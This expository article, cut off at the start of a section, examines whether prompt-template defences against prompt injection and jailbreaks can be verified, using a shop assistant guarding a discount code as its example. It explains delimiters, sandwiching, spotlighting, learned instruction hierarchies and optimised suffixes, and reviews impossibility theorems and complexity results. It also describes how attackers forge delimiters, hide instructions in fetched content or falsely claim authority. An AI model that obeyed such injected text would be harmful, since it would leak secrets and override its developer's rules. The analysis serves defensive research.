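# Whether prompt-template defences in LLM applications can be verified against adversarial inputs

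## What a prompt template is and what verifying one would mean

A prompt template is fixed text that a software developer writes, with a slot for text from someone else. Applications that run on large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) use templates to turn a general model into a translator or a support agent. For each request, the program fills the slot and sends the whole text to the model. Many developers also put security rules in the template. A template defence is wording or layout that the developer hopes will stop the inserted text from changing what the model does. Verifying such a defence means establishing that it works when whoever supplies the inserted text is trying to defeat it, which is much harder than checking that the application behaves well with ordinary users.

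The weakness became widely known in September 2022, when Riley Goodside showed that a sentence in a text to be translated could make OpenAI's GPT-3 ignore the translation task and print a phrase the attacker chose. A longer prompt that warned the model about such tricks also failed. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack "prompt injection", and OWASP, a software-security foundation, now ranks it first among the risks to LLM applications.

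### What the model receives

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The application picks one, appends it and repeats the step until the reply is complete. The probability of a whole reply $y = y_1 y_2 \dots$ to an input $x$ is therefore a product of single steps:

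$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

A developer who works only through the prompt can influence the reply only through $x$.

In a chat application, the developer supplies a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not normally see, and the software adds the user's message under a separate label. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, the program then converts all the messages and their labels into one token sequence, often with control tokens to mark where each role begins, and the model continues that sequence.

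So a template has the general form

$$T(u) = s + u + t$$

where $s$ and $t$ are the developer's fixed text before and after the slot (either may be empty), $u$ is the inserted text, and $+$ joins strings end to end. Role labels and control tokens count as parts of $s$ and $t$. The model gets $T(u)$ as a single sequence, and its reply follows the distribution $p(\cdot \mid T(u))$. At no point does it process $s$ under a guarantee that $u$ cannot alter how $s$ takes effect.

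The example from here on is an online shop's customer-service assistant. In $s$, the developer tells the model that it is the shop's assistant, that the discount code MAPLE-7731 is for orders a manager has approved, and that it must never reveal the code to a customer. The customer's message, $u$, comes next, and $t$ is empty for now. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested a very similar system prompt containing three secrets (an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code). Most of them work at Swept AI, a company that sells such testing. They sensibly advise developers to keep secrets out of prompts wherever possible. The example keeps the code in the prompt because a leak is unusually easy to define, which makes verification much easier than it would be for a rule like "give no medical advice".

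### Why databases can promise more

Programmers have met a similar problem with SQL, the standard database language. Many websites look up users with SQL queries, and careless ones paste the username straight into the query text. An attacker can then enter a "username" that closes the quotation mark and adds a command, such as one to delete a table. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the query with a placeholder and passes the username as a separate argument. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, stresses that the database engine can never interpret this input as an instruction, whatever it contains. This protection follows from how the database works, so nobody has to test the query against a list of malicious usernames.

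$T(u)$ is the template with the input $u$ pasted in. In 2022 Willison hoped for an LLM interface with two parameters, one for instructions and one for data. He noted that one GPT-3 model already had such an interface, but injection through its data field still worked. Separate fields are of little use if the model treats their contents alike. By April 2023 he had concluded that separating instructions from data in this way was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on current architectures.

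In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model treat the developer's prompt separately from the data. Their front end puts reserved tokens between the two and removes imitations of those tokens from the data. They then fine-tune the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct reply ignores it. The front end is ordinary code, so a programmer could prove that no reserved token remains in the data. But the model only learns from examples to ignore instructions there, and Chen and colleagues can only report how often attacks succeed, which is rarely for hand-written attacks and much more often for machine-optimised ones.

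Telephone networks once had the same fault. As Chen and colleagues recount, early phone switches detected that a caller had hung up by a 2600 Hz tone on the voice line, and a hobbyist found that a toy whistle from a cereal box could produce the tone and get him free calls. Phone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) consider the LLM case worse because instructions and data share a channel and also look alike. They would like a separate channel for instructions but see no straightforward way to create one with current models.

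OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* guide likens the developer's message to a function definition and the user's message to the function's arguments. The analogy is a fair account of how developers should use the two fields, but it would mislead as a security model, because a user's message, unlike a function's argument, can change which instructions the model follows.

### Jailbreaks and injections

Attacks on the shop are named according to who writes $u$ and whose rules the attack breaks. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce something its developer has ruled out, such as instructions for a weapon. Chen and colleagues describe this as a contest between the model provider and the user. Prompt injection also involves the application developer, here the shop, because the attacker works against the instructions in the shop's template. A customer who talks the assistant into printing the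 discount code is using direct prompt injection. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in a source such as a product review, which the assistant later fetches to answer somebody else's question. The customer in the chat is then a bystander or the victim.

Sources differ on whether to separate jailbreaking from prompt injection. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, objects that NIST, the US standards agency, files jailbreaking under direct prompt injection. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) treats both as the same event, in which lower-ranking text overrides higher-ranking text. In the notation used here, both are choices of $u$, but a test for one can miss the other. Hines and colleagues give the example of a polite request to transfer fifty dollars, which is harmless when the account holder types it but an attack when the identically worded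 request appears in a document that the model is summarising.

### How the defences work

The simplest defence is a security rule in $s$ never to reveal the code, no matter who asks or why. It relies on the model to follow that rule even when text in $u$ contradicts it.

Delimiters mark where the customer's text begins and ends. The shop puts $u$ between two tags and adds to $s$ a statement that anything between them is data. An attacker who knows the tags can type the closing one and then write text that appears to come from the developer, which is why Hines and colleagues advise against fixed delimiters and suggest a new random marker for each request. If the marker has $k$ characters from a set of $N$, the chance of guessing it is $1/N^k$; five characters from a set of 30 give about 24 million possibilities. Salesforce's *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching* recommends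 the same precaution to its developers. A random marker makes the boundary hard to forge, but the model may still follow instructions inside the boundary. A support assistant will have particular trouble ignoring them, because the customer's message is itself a request that the assistant is meant to act on.

Sandwiching uses $t$ to repeat the task and the rule after the customer's message. Schulhoff's *Sandwich Defense* gives the example of a translation prompt that ends with a reminder that the job is to translate the text above. The shop would end its prompt with a reminder that the assistant must not disclose the code. The rationale is that the attacker succeeds by distracting the model, so the developer's instructions should come last.

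A developer can also declare priority levels, as Deep and colleagues did when they labelled the system prompt "Priority 0 (immutable)" and the user's input "Priority 2". These labels are only more words in $s$, but they are easy to confuse with a ranking that the model has learned in training. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) describes a learned ranking, which OpenAI produced by training models to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. To use a learned ranking, the shop would keep the same $T(u)$ and switch to a different model.

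Hines and colleagues at Microsoft use the term spotlighting for a family of methods that mark outside text, such as the product review. Delimiting is the weakest of these. In datamarking, the program replaces every space in the review with an unusual character, and $s$ states that text containing this character is not a source of instructions. In encoding, the program converts the whole review to a code such as base64, which capable models can read. Both methods change the template to $T(u) = s + f(u) + t$, where $f$ is the transformation, so the attacker now has to choose what to feed into $f$. Hines and colleagues reject ROT13, a simple letter substitution, because an attacker can submit scrambled text that $f$ turns into a readable instruction. They prefer base64, which they call a one-way transformation that the attacker cannot control. That seems too strong, because base64 is also reversible.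 Its alphabet limits the attacker, since it has no spaces and hardly any punctuation. In any case, the model has to decode the review to use it, so a hidden instruction still reaches the model, though more clearly marked as outside text.

Hines and colleagues admit that it is uncertain why Spotlighting helps. Google tried a variant that inserts a marker every eight characters in emails. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) attributes the benefit mainly to the markers breaking up the tokens of the attacker's trigger phrases, and says the method will probably work poorly in some languages. If that explanation is right, the markers help mainly by making the attack harder for the model to read, rather than by teaching it to treat text according to its source.

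The last defence hands the writing of $t$ to a program. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, call it RPO and designed it against jailbreaks. It produces a suffix of 20 tokens that goes after the user's text. The program starts with a harmful request $x$ and a set $\mathcal{A}(x)$ of versions of it that known attacks generate. It picks the version that makes the forbidden reply most probable with the current suffix in place. It then tries out replacements for the tokens of $t$ and keeps those that make a refusal most probable. Written as one objective:

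$$\min_t \; L_{\text{safe}}(x^*, t) \quad \text{where} \quad x^* = \arg\min_{x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)} L_{\text{adv}}(x', t)$$

Here $L_{\text{safe}}$ and $L_{\text{adv}}$ are the negative log-probabilities of the refusal and of the forbidden reply. Zhou and colleagues ran 500 steps of this procedure on 25 requests and three attack methods, picking a new worst attack only every 50 steps to save computation. The shop could adapt the method by making "I can't share that code" the target reply. It would then have a defence against the worst attack in $\mathcal{A}$, to the extent that the search succeeded. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) later broke RPO, Spotlighting and sandwiching in *The Attacker Moves Second*, using attacks tuned to each defence.

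### Four claims about the discount code

The shop must first state the property it wants to verify, which is that no reply reveals the code. Checking this requires an oracle, a fixed test that decides whether each output breaks the rule. Let $O(y) = 1$ if the reply $y$ contains the string MAPLE-7731, ignoring case, and $O(y) = 0$ otherwise. Deep and colleagues used a substring match of this sort, which is fast and always gives the same verdict for the same reply. As they acknowledge, it misses a code that the model spells out letter by letter or encodes in base64. In some of their campaigns, the attacker learned about a secret just from how the refusals changed with the question, which no check on single replies would catch.

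The choice of oracle can determine the result before the test is run. One defence that Deep and colleagues tested is a filter outside the model that blocks any reply containing pieces of the system prompt. The scoring found no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But the filter and the scoring both rely on substring matching, so this result was almost guaranteed, and it doesn't show how many disguised leaks got past both.

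Let $p(u)$ be the probability that $O(Y) = 1$ when $Y$ is a reply to $T(u)$. Let $U$ be the set of all messages that fit within the model's input limit, and $\varepsilon$ the leak probability the shop will tolerate. Every claim below applies to a specific model. OpenAI warns that different snapshots within one model family can produce different results, so a claim may not hold after a change of model.

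The strongest is a **worst-case guarantee**:

$$\text{for every } u \in U: \quad p(u) \le \varepsilon$$

Ideally, $\varepsilon$ would be 0, but sampling usually leaves even absurd replies a tiny probability, so the shop might settle for one in a million per reply. Nasr and colleagues point out that computer security normally defines its formal properties similarly, over all possible attackers within stated limits on computation. Because the bound covers every message, it still holds for each reply when an attacker knows the template and spends months searching for the best message.

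A **limited-input guarantee** has the same form over a smaller set $S$:

$$\text{for every } u \in S: \quad p(u) \le \varepsilon$$

$S$ might contain 500 recorded customer questions, each followed by up to 20 tokens of the attacker's choosing. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about $10^{90}$ such endings. The shop could never test them all, so it would need a proof. Zhou and colleagues prove a related but weaker guarantee for RPO, which is that the suffix does not raise the attack success rate on the requests and against the attacker used in the optimisation. This compares the rates with and without the suffix but does not bound $p(u)$, and they add that the benefit may shrink against a stronger attacker.

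A **statistical certificate** replaces "for every" with an average over a stated distribution $D$ of messages. With confidence $1 - \delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{u \sim D}\,[\,p(u)\,] \le \varepsilon$$

Suppose the shop draws 3,000 messages independently from its ordinary customer traffic, runs each one once and finds no leak. If the true leak rate were 0.1%, the probability of finding no leaks would be $0.999^{3000}$, just under 5%. The shop can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the leak rate in that traffic is at most 0.1%.

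The weakest claim is a **report that no tested attack succeeded**. For attacks $u_1, \dots, u_m$ and the replies $y_1, \dots, y_m$ that the shop observed:

$$O(y_1) = \dots = O(y_m) = 0$$

The allowed inputs are the $m$ attacks, no observed leaks are tolerated, and there is no $\varepsilon$. Even for an attack on the list, one clean reply does not show that $p(u_i)$ is small.

A worst-case guarantee implies the limited-input guarantee for any $S$ and the certificate for any $D$. A limited-input guarantee implies a certificate only if $D$ stays inside $S$. None of these implications holds in reverse.

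Passing every test does not certify a template, because the list of attacks is not a random sample from any distribution the shop cares about. Suppose the list holds 1,000 attacks in one familiar style, and the model refuses that style and little else. The model would pass every test, but its leak rate in real traffic could be almost anything. Hines and colleagues encountered a mild version of this problem. When they added worked examples of attacks to the system prompt, the attack success rate fell below 5%, but they warned against trusting the figure because the examples and the test attacks reflected the same knowledge of typical tactics.

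Putting test results into a formula does not help either. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, choose the delimiters at random from a list of $n$ pairs. For an attacker who knows the list, they give the probability of a breach as

$$P_w = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar{P}$$

where $\bar{P}$ is the average success rate of attacks that guess the wrong pair. With $n = 100$ and $\bar{P} = 5\%$ this comes to 5.95%. The $1/n$ is a genuine probability, since the defender's own program makes the random choice. The estimate of $\bar{P}$, though, comes from tests with 20 attack variants. If someone finds an attack that works 60% of the time without guessing the delimiters, $P_w$ for that attack is about 60%, and a longer list of delimiters would barely change it.

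A certificate also does not give a limited-input guarantee. Suppose one message in $S$ makes the model print the code every time, but ordinary customers send it only once in ten million messages. It adds almost nothing to the average over customer traffic, so the shop's 0.1% certificate can still be correct. But an attacker who finds this message can send it whenever they like.

The step from $S$ to $U$ fails because a proof for the 500 recorded questions with up to 20 added tokens puts no limit on $p(u)$ for a message with 21 added tokens, or for one that opens with an unrecorded question.

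## Theorems that say no template can be safe for every input

Exhaustive testing is infeasible even for short messages. Suppose the shop limits customers to 50 tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000. There are then $100{,}000^{50} = 10^{250}$ possible 50-token messages. A machine that had tried a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than $10^{27}$.

A proof could still cover them all, because it can treat a whole set of inputs at once. If the shop's program cut every reply to nine characters, no message could get the ten-character code MAPLE-7731 into a reply. That argument takes one sentence and covers all $10^{250}$ cases, though only because it ignores the model. For a simple enough model, a proof can also deal with the model's own computation. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, study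 attention, the step in which a transformer (the standard LLM architecture) combines information from many tokens into a weighted average. Take a toy model with a single attention step that decides between a safe reply and a leak. Its score for leaking has the form

$$f(u) = c + \frac{A(u)}{B(u)}$$

and it leaks when $f(u) > 0$. $A$ and $B$ are sums with one term per token, and $B$ is always positive, so the model leaks exactly when $A(u) + c\,B(u) > 0$. This is again a sum with one term per token. A verifier can therefore build the most dangerous message by picking the worst token for each position separately, which takes 5 million evaluations for 50 positions. If that message is safe, so are all the others.

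The shortcut fails once the model has two attention steps, whether side by side or in successive layers. Feng and Stiller prove that certification is then co-NP-complete in general, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. Current LLMs have many attention steps in each of dozens of layers, so the shortcut can't certify a template on them. But the large number of possible inputs isn't proof that a worst-case guarantee is impossible. Three papers try to show that it is, each from different assumptions.

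### Behavior Expectation Bounds

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) conclude that a long enough prompt can trigger any behaviour that a model has a nonzero probability of showing. Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores every sentence for a given behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and measures a model by the expected score of its next sentence.

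They write the model's probability distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved and a well-behaved component:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

One can think of the components as different parts of the training data, such as abusive forums and polite ones. Before any prompt, the bad component has weight $\alpha$. A prompt $x$ changes the weights, because text that is more typical of one component makes the model continue more like that component. In log-odds, Bayes' rule gives

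$$\log\frac{w_-(x)}{w_+(x)} = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \log\frac{P_-(x)}{P_+(x)}$$

where $w_-$ and $w_+$ are the weights after the prompt. The main assumption is that the two components stay distinguishable. However long the text already is, another sentence drawn from $P_-$ must raise the log-odds by more than some fixed $\beta$ on average. The unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

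Suppose the bad component starts with a weight of one in a million, which is a log-odds of −13.8, and each adversarial sentence raises that by one nat. After 14 sentences the two components are about even. Bringing the expected score within 0.01 of the bad component's own level takes about 20 sentences by the theorem's formula. The required length grows only with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$, so if safety training made the behaviour a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need 7 more sentences.

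A defensive prefix has the same limited effect. If the shop's rules cut the odds of the bad component a thousandfold, they subtract $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats, and the attacker again needs about 7 more sentences. Wolf and colleagues treat this case in a separate theorem on preset aligning prompts. For a prefix $s$ of $|s|$ sentences, the additional attack length is

$$\frac{\beta'}{\beta}\,|s| + \frac{\sigma}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{|s|}{\delta}} + 1$$

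Here $\beta'$ is the most that a sentence of the prefix adds on average in favour of the good component, $\sigma$ describes how much the effect varies, and the result holds with probability $1-\delta$. If the shop's prefix has seven sentences worth one nat each, the first term is 7, as in the simple sum. With $\sigma/\beta = 0.35$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the square root term adds almost 3, and the total is about 11. The simple sum gives the average case, and the theorem adds a margin for unfavourable variation. In both, a longer prefix means that an attack must be proportionally longer, but it never makes the template immune.

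Real models may need much shorter attacks than this example. Wolf and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on the LLaMA family for behaviours such as low agreeableness. Because nobody can extract the true $P_-$, they used a copy of the model fine-tuned to behave badly in its place. They put $\log(1/\alpha)$ between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20, which implies an attack of one to six sentences. For Llama 2 13B chat, the fitted value was three sentences, close to the length at which the model began to behave badly. Adding its default aligning prompt increased the required length by about one sentence. They also found that $\beta$ was about five times larger after safety training, and conjecture that the training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

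The usual one-line summary of the result is too strong, because a nonzero probability of bad behaviour doesn't guarantee that a prompt can raise it. If a model ignores its input and is rude in one sentence out of a million, no prompt can make rudeness more likely. The theorem requires a component that has a fixed weight $\alpha$ and stays bad after any text. This model has no such component, since the probability of a long rude passage shrinks towards zero as the passage gets longer. Real LLMs do adapt to their input, and the LLaMA experiments suggest that they contain something close to the required components, but whether they do is an empirical question.

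The shop's rule also fits the framework awkwardly. The bad component must misbehave after every prompt, including those that never mention MAPLE-7731, and it is hard to believe that any part of a model would print this string without having seen it. The shop could restart the argument from the model's distribution after it has read $s$, but would then have to assume that this distribution has a component that keeps disclosing the code. Wolf and colleagues also place the aligning text before the attack and assume that it is typical text of the good component, so their theorem doesn't cover sandwiching. The same arithmetic would work there if a fixed reminder could take away only a limited number of nats. The difference seems likely to be only a matter of degree, but this case needs its own proof.

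Finally, the result applies to prompts that are long enough. Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length could in theory prevent such attacks. But when an attack takes only one to six sentences, the shop would have to set the limit so low that ordinary customers would reach it.

*TRAP* (2026), a benchmark of whether models can work with documents without disclosing the private details in them, includes a simpler theorem about system prompts. It assumes that at each of the $N$ positions in an attack, the chance of an event that triggers a leak is above some fixed $\lambda > 0$. The leak probability is then at least $1-(1-\lambda)^N$, which approaches 1 as the attack gets longer. The speed of that approach depends on $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is one in a billion, the attacker would need about 700 million tokens for a 50% chance of a leak, far beyond the input limit of an ordinary chatbot.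 *TRAP* justifies $\lambda > 0$ on the grounds that sampling gives every reply some tiny probability, which rules out $\varepsilon = 0$ but not an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million. This reasoning fails under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, and the benchmark used greedy decoding wherever the model supported it.

### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that perfect protection against prompt injection is impossible as long as the developer's text and the customer's text pass through the same representations inside the model.

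Their argument begins with provenance, that is, who wrote a given piece of text. Let $Z$ be the internal state at some position, the list of numbers that the model computes there. A detector sees only $Z$ and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally likely beforehand, the best possible detector is wrong with probability

$$P_e^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{trusted}}, P_{\text{untrusted}})\bigr)$$

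TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, the best detector is still wrong 5% of the time. This formula is a standard, undisputed result in statistics.

The next step is that attention gives the customer's tokens some weight in the computation that leads to refusals and tool calls. This is true of any assistant that reads the question before answering. Then comes training, which can only cover a finite number of wordings, while there is no end to the ways of phrasing or encoding one request. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the shared pipeline can guarantee a property they call Semantic-Faithful Control (SFC):

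$$u \equiv u' \;\Rightarrow\; \Pi\,Y(s+u) = \Pi\,Y(s+u')$$

Here $u \equiv u'$ means that the messages $u$ and $u'$ have the same relevant meaning. $Y$ is the model's distribution over actions, and $\Pi$ keeps only the decisions with authority, such as whether to refuse or to call a tool. For example, if two customers ask for the discount code, one in plain words and one with meaningless characters added at the end, the model must refuse both with exactly the same probability.

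Exact equality is a very strict requirement, and the wrong one for the shop. If the assistant gives out the code once in ten million times for the plain request and twice in ten million for the other, it violates SFC, but both rates are well within a limit of one in a million. An assistant that gives the code to everyone who asks, however they word it, satisfies SFC. So a proof that SFC is unattainable would not show that $p(u) \le \varepsilon$ fails for any message.

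The claim that the provenance error is above zero depends on the trusted and untrusted distributions overlapping. Overlap is easy to prove for the raw vectors that the model looks up for each token, because the word "the" has the same vector in the system prompt and in the customer's message. But the model's output depends on later states, which also reflect the surrounding text. Pant and colleagues assume overlap in these states without proving it. They argue that complete separation would leave the model unable to process user input in the same space as instructions.

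A theorem from the year before casts doubt on this assumption. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that, with probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts lead to different internal states at the last token. They also show that ordinary training preserves this property. The proof relies on the state depending so smoothly on the weights that two different prompts can produce the same state only for a set of weight values with probability zero. They also compared billions of pairs of prompts on six models and found no pair with the same state.

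They were not writing about prompt injection, but their result applies to the shop's template, which has a fixed $s$ and an empty $t$. The state at any position identifies the whole text up to that point, including its length, so an ideal detector could tell whether the position lies in $s$ or in $u$. The distributions then don't overlap, so the distance is 1 and the minimum error is 0. The distributions can still overlap if the detector has to work across many templates, because the same opening words may come entirely from the developer in one application and partly from the user in another.

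This doesn't show that template defences work. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) points out, when summarising the proof, that computers store the model's numbers with finite precision, so a result about real numbers doesn't automatically carry over. More importantly, a model may retain the information about who wrote each part of the input and still not use it. The obstacle would then be what the model has learned, which is a practical problem rather than an impossibility.

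*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* also sketches an extension of the proof from internal states to output distributions. If it holds, almost any two different messages lead to slightly different output probabilities, whatever they mean. The sketch covers the probabilities of all tokens rather than only the decisions that $\Pi$ picks out, but an exact tie in those decisions would presumably be just as unlikely. SFC would then fail for nearly every ordinary transformer, for a reason that has little to do with attackers.

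Pant and colleagues offer measurements in support of overlap. They compared 300 texts from collections of system prompts with 300 user messages, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average internal state over each text. The maximum mean discrepancy between the two sets, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.61 at the first layer, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at layer 31. They read this as substantial overlap throughout. But two distributions that never overlap can have a low discrepancy if they lie close together, so the measure can't establish the overlap the theorem requires. Comparing system prompts with unrelated chat messages also mixes up who wrote a text with what it is about.

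The end of the proof also has a gap. Pant and colleagues show that correct behaviour on the training examples doesn't certify correct behaviour on some unseen wording $u^*$, and they infer that the SFC equation fails for $u^*$. But an uncertified claim can still be true, and someone might certify it another way, such as by analysing the trained weights, as Feng and Stiller do for their toy models. The proof therefore shows only the familiar point that passing a finite list of examples is not a worst-case guarantee.

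Their own behavioural test was inconclusive. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused the harmful request under all five attack techniques, though the injected text changed the length and wording of the replies. They acknowledge that these changes are not SFC violations under the strict definition. They point instead to published attack strings, of the kind automated searches produce, that turn refusals into compliance on other models. They also exclude designs that keep the two kinds of text apart by construction or leave authorisation to code outside the model.

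*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives an informal argument that assumes nothing about internal states. Suppose the shop lets its assistant apply the discount, without showing the code, whenever a manager has approved the order. A customer writes that the manager approved it this morning. The text is identical whether this is true or false, so the model's reply follows the same distribution in both cases. If the assistant believes the claim, liars get the discount, and if it doesn't, honest customers are refused it. Separating instructions from data perfectly would not help, because the liar's message contains a false statement of fact and no instruction to ignore.

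They built 4,200 pairs of emails. The two emails in each pair differ in a single clause, and one claims an authority that the user never gave. Two classifiers designed to detect prompt injection could hardly tell the versions apart, with AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59 (guessing scores 0.5). I think this is the most convincing of the impossibility arguments, but its scope is narrow.

The impossibility result applies to rules that depend on facts missing from the text. An assistant with access to the shop's order records could check the claim against them. The rule never to reveal the code to a customer doesn't depend on any such fact, so the assistant can refuse every request for the code without breaking a rule.

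### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper $D$ that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. A function $f$ scores how badly the model behaves on a prompt, and prompts that score below a threshold $\tau$ count as safe. They prove that no wrapper can combine three properties:

- continuity: similar prompts have similar rewrites
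- utility preservation: $D(x) = x$ for every safe prompt
- completeness: $f(D(x)) < \tau$ for every prompt

To see why, let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with $f(x) = x$ and $\tau = 0.5$. The wrapper $D$ must leave safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. By continuity it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, where the score is exactly $\tau$ instead of below it. The general proof works the same way on any connected space, meaning one in which no gap separates the safe prompts from the unsafe ones. A discontinuous wrapper could avoid the problem by sending everything from 0.5 upwards to 0.

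Bhatt and colleagues wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the deductions are sound, but their assumptions don't describe a prompt template. A template turns $u$ into $s + u + t$, which is longer than $u$ unless both $s$ and $t$ are empty. It therefore changes every prompt, safe or not, so the theorem's conclusion that the wrapper leaves some borderline prompt unchanged is false for every template.

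Two relaxed versions come closer. In one, the wrapper may rewrite safe prompts as long as their scores stay exactly the same. A security template is unlikely to meet this condition, because its purpose is to change how the model behaves. In the other, the scores of safe prompts may shift by up to $\eta$, and at least one prompt is still guaranteed to score $\tau - \eta$ or more after rewriting. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, that guarantee is a score of at least 0.4, which may be on the safe side of the threshold. The more a template improves the scores of safe prompts, the larger $\eta$ has to be and the less the theorem rules out.

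Even a message that lands exactly on the threshold would do the shop no harm. If $f$ is the leak probability and $\tau$ is one in a million, the theorem implies that some message leaks with probability exactly one in a million, which the worst-case guarantee $p(u) \le \varepsilon$ allows. Bhatt and colleagues similarly note that the result is true but harmless if the behaviour at the threshold is a polite refusal. Their stronger theorem shows that some prompts stay strictly above the threshold, but it also requires that the wrapper leave safe prompts unchanged and that the score rise more steeply near the boundary than the wrapper can compensate for.

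The assumption that prompts form a connected space is unnatural, because real prompts are discrete strings of tokens. Bhatt and colleagues extend the scores from a finite set of prompts to a continuous space, but the borderline point might then lie between strings and not be a prompt anyone could type. They address this objection with a theorem for finite sets. If a wrapper leaves safe prompts unchanged and never maps two prompts to the same result, every unsafe prompt stays unsafe, so a complete wrapper must merge some prompts.

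A template never merges two messages, since anyone who knows $s$ and $t$ can strip them off and recover $u$. But it changes safe prompts, so this theorem doesn't apply to it either. For the wrappers the theorem does cover, merging is hardly a drawback. A program that replaced every dangerous message with "Hello" would be complete and would leave all safe messages unchanged. However, it would have to recognise every dangerous message, which is the original problem.

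One could also count the template as part of the model and let $f(u)$ be the score of the reply to $T(u)$. The theorems then concern any further wrapper placed in front. But they assume that some messages are unsafe, and the shop wants to find out whether any are. Bhatt and colleagues report that GPT-5-Mini's scores never exceeded the threshold of 0.5 in their data, and correctly conclude that their theorems do not apply to it at that threshold.

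The Trilemma's experiments provide little evidence about templates. They scored GPT-3.5 Turbo on a two-dimensional map of prompt styles, where 66 of the 82 filled cells were unsafe. In the main comparison the wrapper changed nothing, so the predicted and observed unsafe cells had to match. A more informative test used a smooth wrapper that moved prompts almost sideways across the map. The theorem predicted that 3 particular cells would stay unsafe, and they did, along with 65 others. Discontinuous wrappers that could move a prompt by up to eight cells left no unsafe cells, but they only moved points on the map and did not rewrite actual prompts. No scholarly reply to the Trilemma seems to have appeared.

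### Whether an attacker can find the bad input

A bad input may exist but be impossible to find in practice. Suppose a model prints the code only if the message contains a certain random 50-character password. A worst-case guarantee is false for this model, but an attacker without the password has no realistic chance of getting the code. Feng and Stiller cite work on hidden triggers in transformers that, under cryptographic assumptions, testers cannot find.

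Their own results describe this asymmetry in terms of computational complexity. Anyone can confirm that a message leaks by running the model on it. Deciding whether such a message exists is NP-complete, which puts it in a large family of problems whose solutions are easy to check but that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general. Certifying that no such message exists is co-NP-complete, so unless NP equals co-NP, which most experts believe is false, some safe models have no short proof of safety that a computer could check quickly.

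Designing a defence is harder still. Feng and Stiller consider how to find a modification of limited length, such as a template, that prevents leaks on every prompt and keeps a list of harmless replies intact. The designer has to find one $s$ that works against all $u$, which puts the problem a level above NP in the standard hierarchy. All these results are about the hardest cases in a broad class of models, so they don't show that any particular LLM is hard to attack or to certify.

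Of the three impossibility papers, only Wolf and colleagues give a practical method for finding an input that defeats the template. They prove that, under an additional assumption, most sufficiently long texts sampled from the bad component will do so, and in their experiments a fine-tuned copy of the model could write such texts. Pant and colleagues give no method and don't estimate how much effort finding such an input would take.

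Bhatt and colleagues compare how many steps an attacker needs with how many checks a defender needs. If every step of an attack raises the score by at least 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker needs at most 100 steps. A defender who checks every cell of a grid with 25 divisions in each of ten dimensions needs about $10^{14}$ checks. This comparison assumes that the attacker always finds an improvement and that the defender learns nothing about other cells from checking one. Bhatt and colleagues concede that defences which generalise could avoid checking exponentially many cells.

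Feng and Stiller compared whether a leaking prompt exists with whether a search finds one. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models to memorise made-up secrets and then to refuse requests for them. For each secret, they ran all 4,096 prompts that a small grammar could produce and recorded which ones leaked it. A separate automated search, which was not limited to those prompts, failed to extract 15 of the secrets within 256 queries. Ten of those 15 leaked on at least one prompt in the grammar. For some secrets, very few prompts worked. If only one of the 4,096 leaks, a tester who picks prompts at random has to try 3,892 of them for a 95% chance of finding it.

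## What has been proved: filters against limited edits, and code around the model

A search that finds no leaking message may have missed one, so a proof would be stronger evidence than any amount of testing. Proofs about language models exist, but none covers a template defence on a current chat model. They either assume the attacker can make only small edits to a known input or concern program code outside the model.

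### Verifying the network itself

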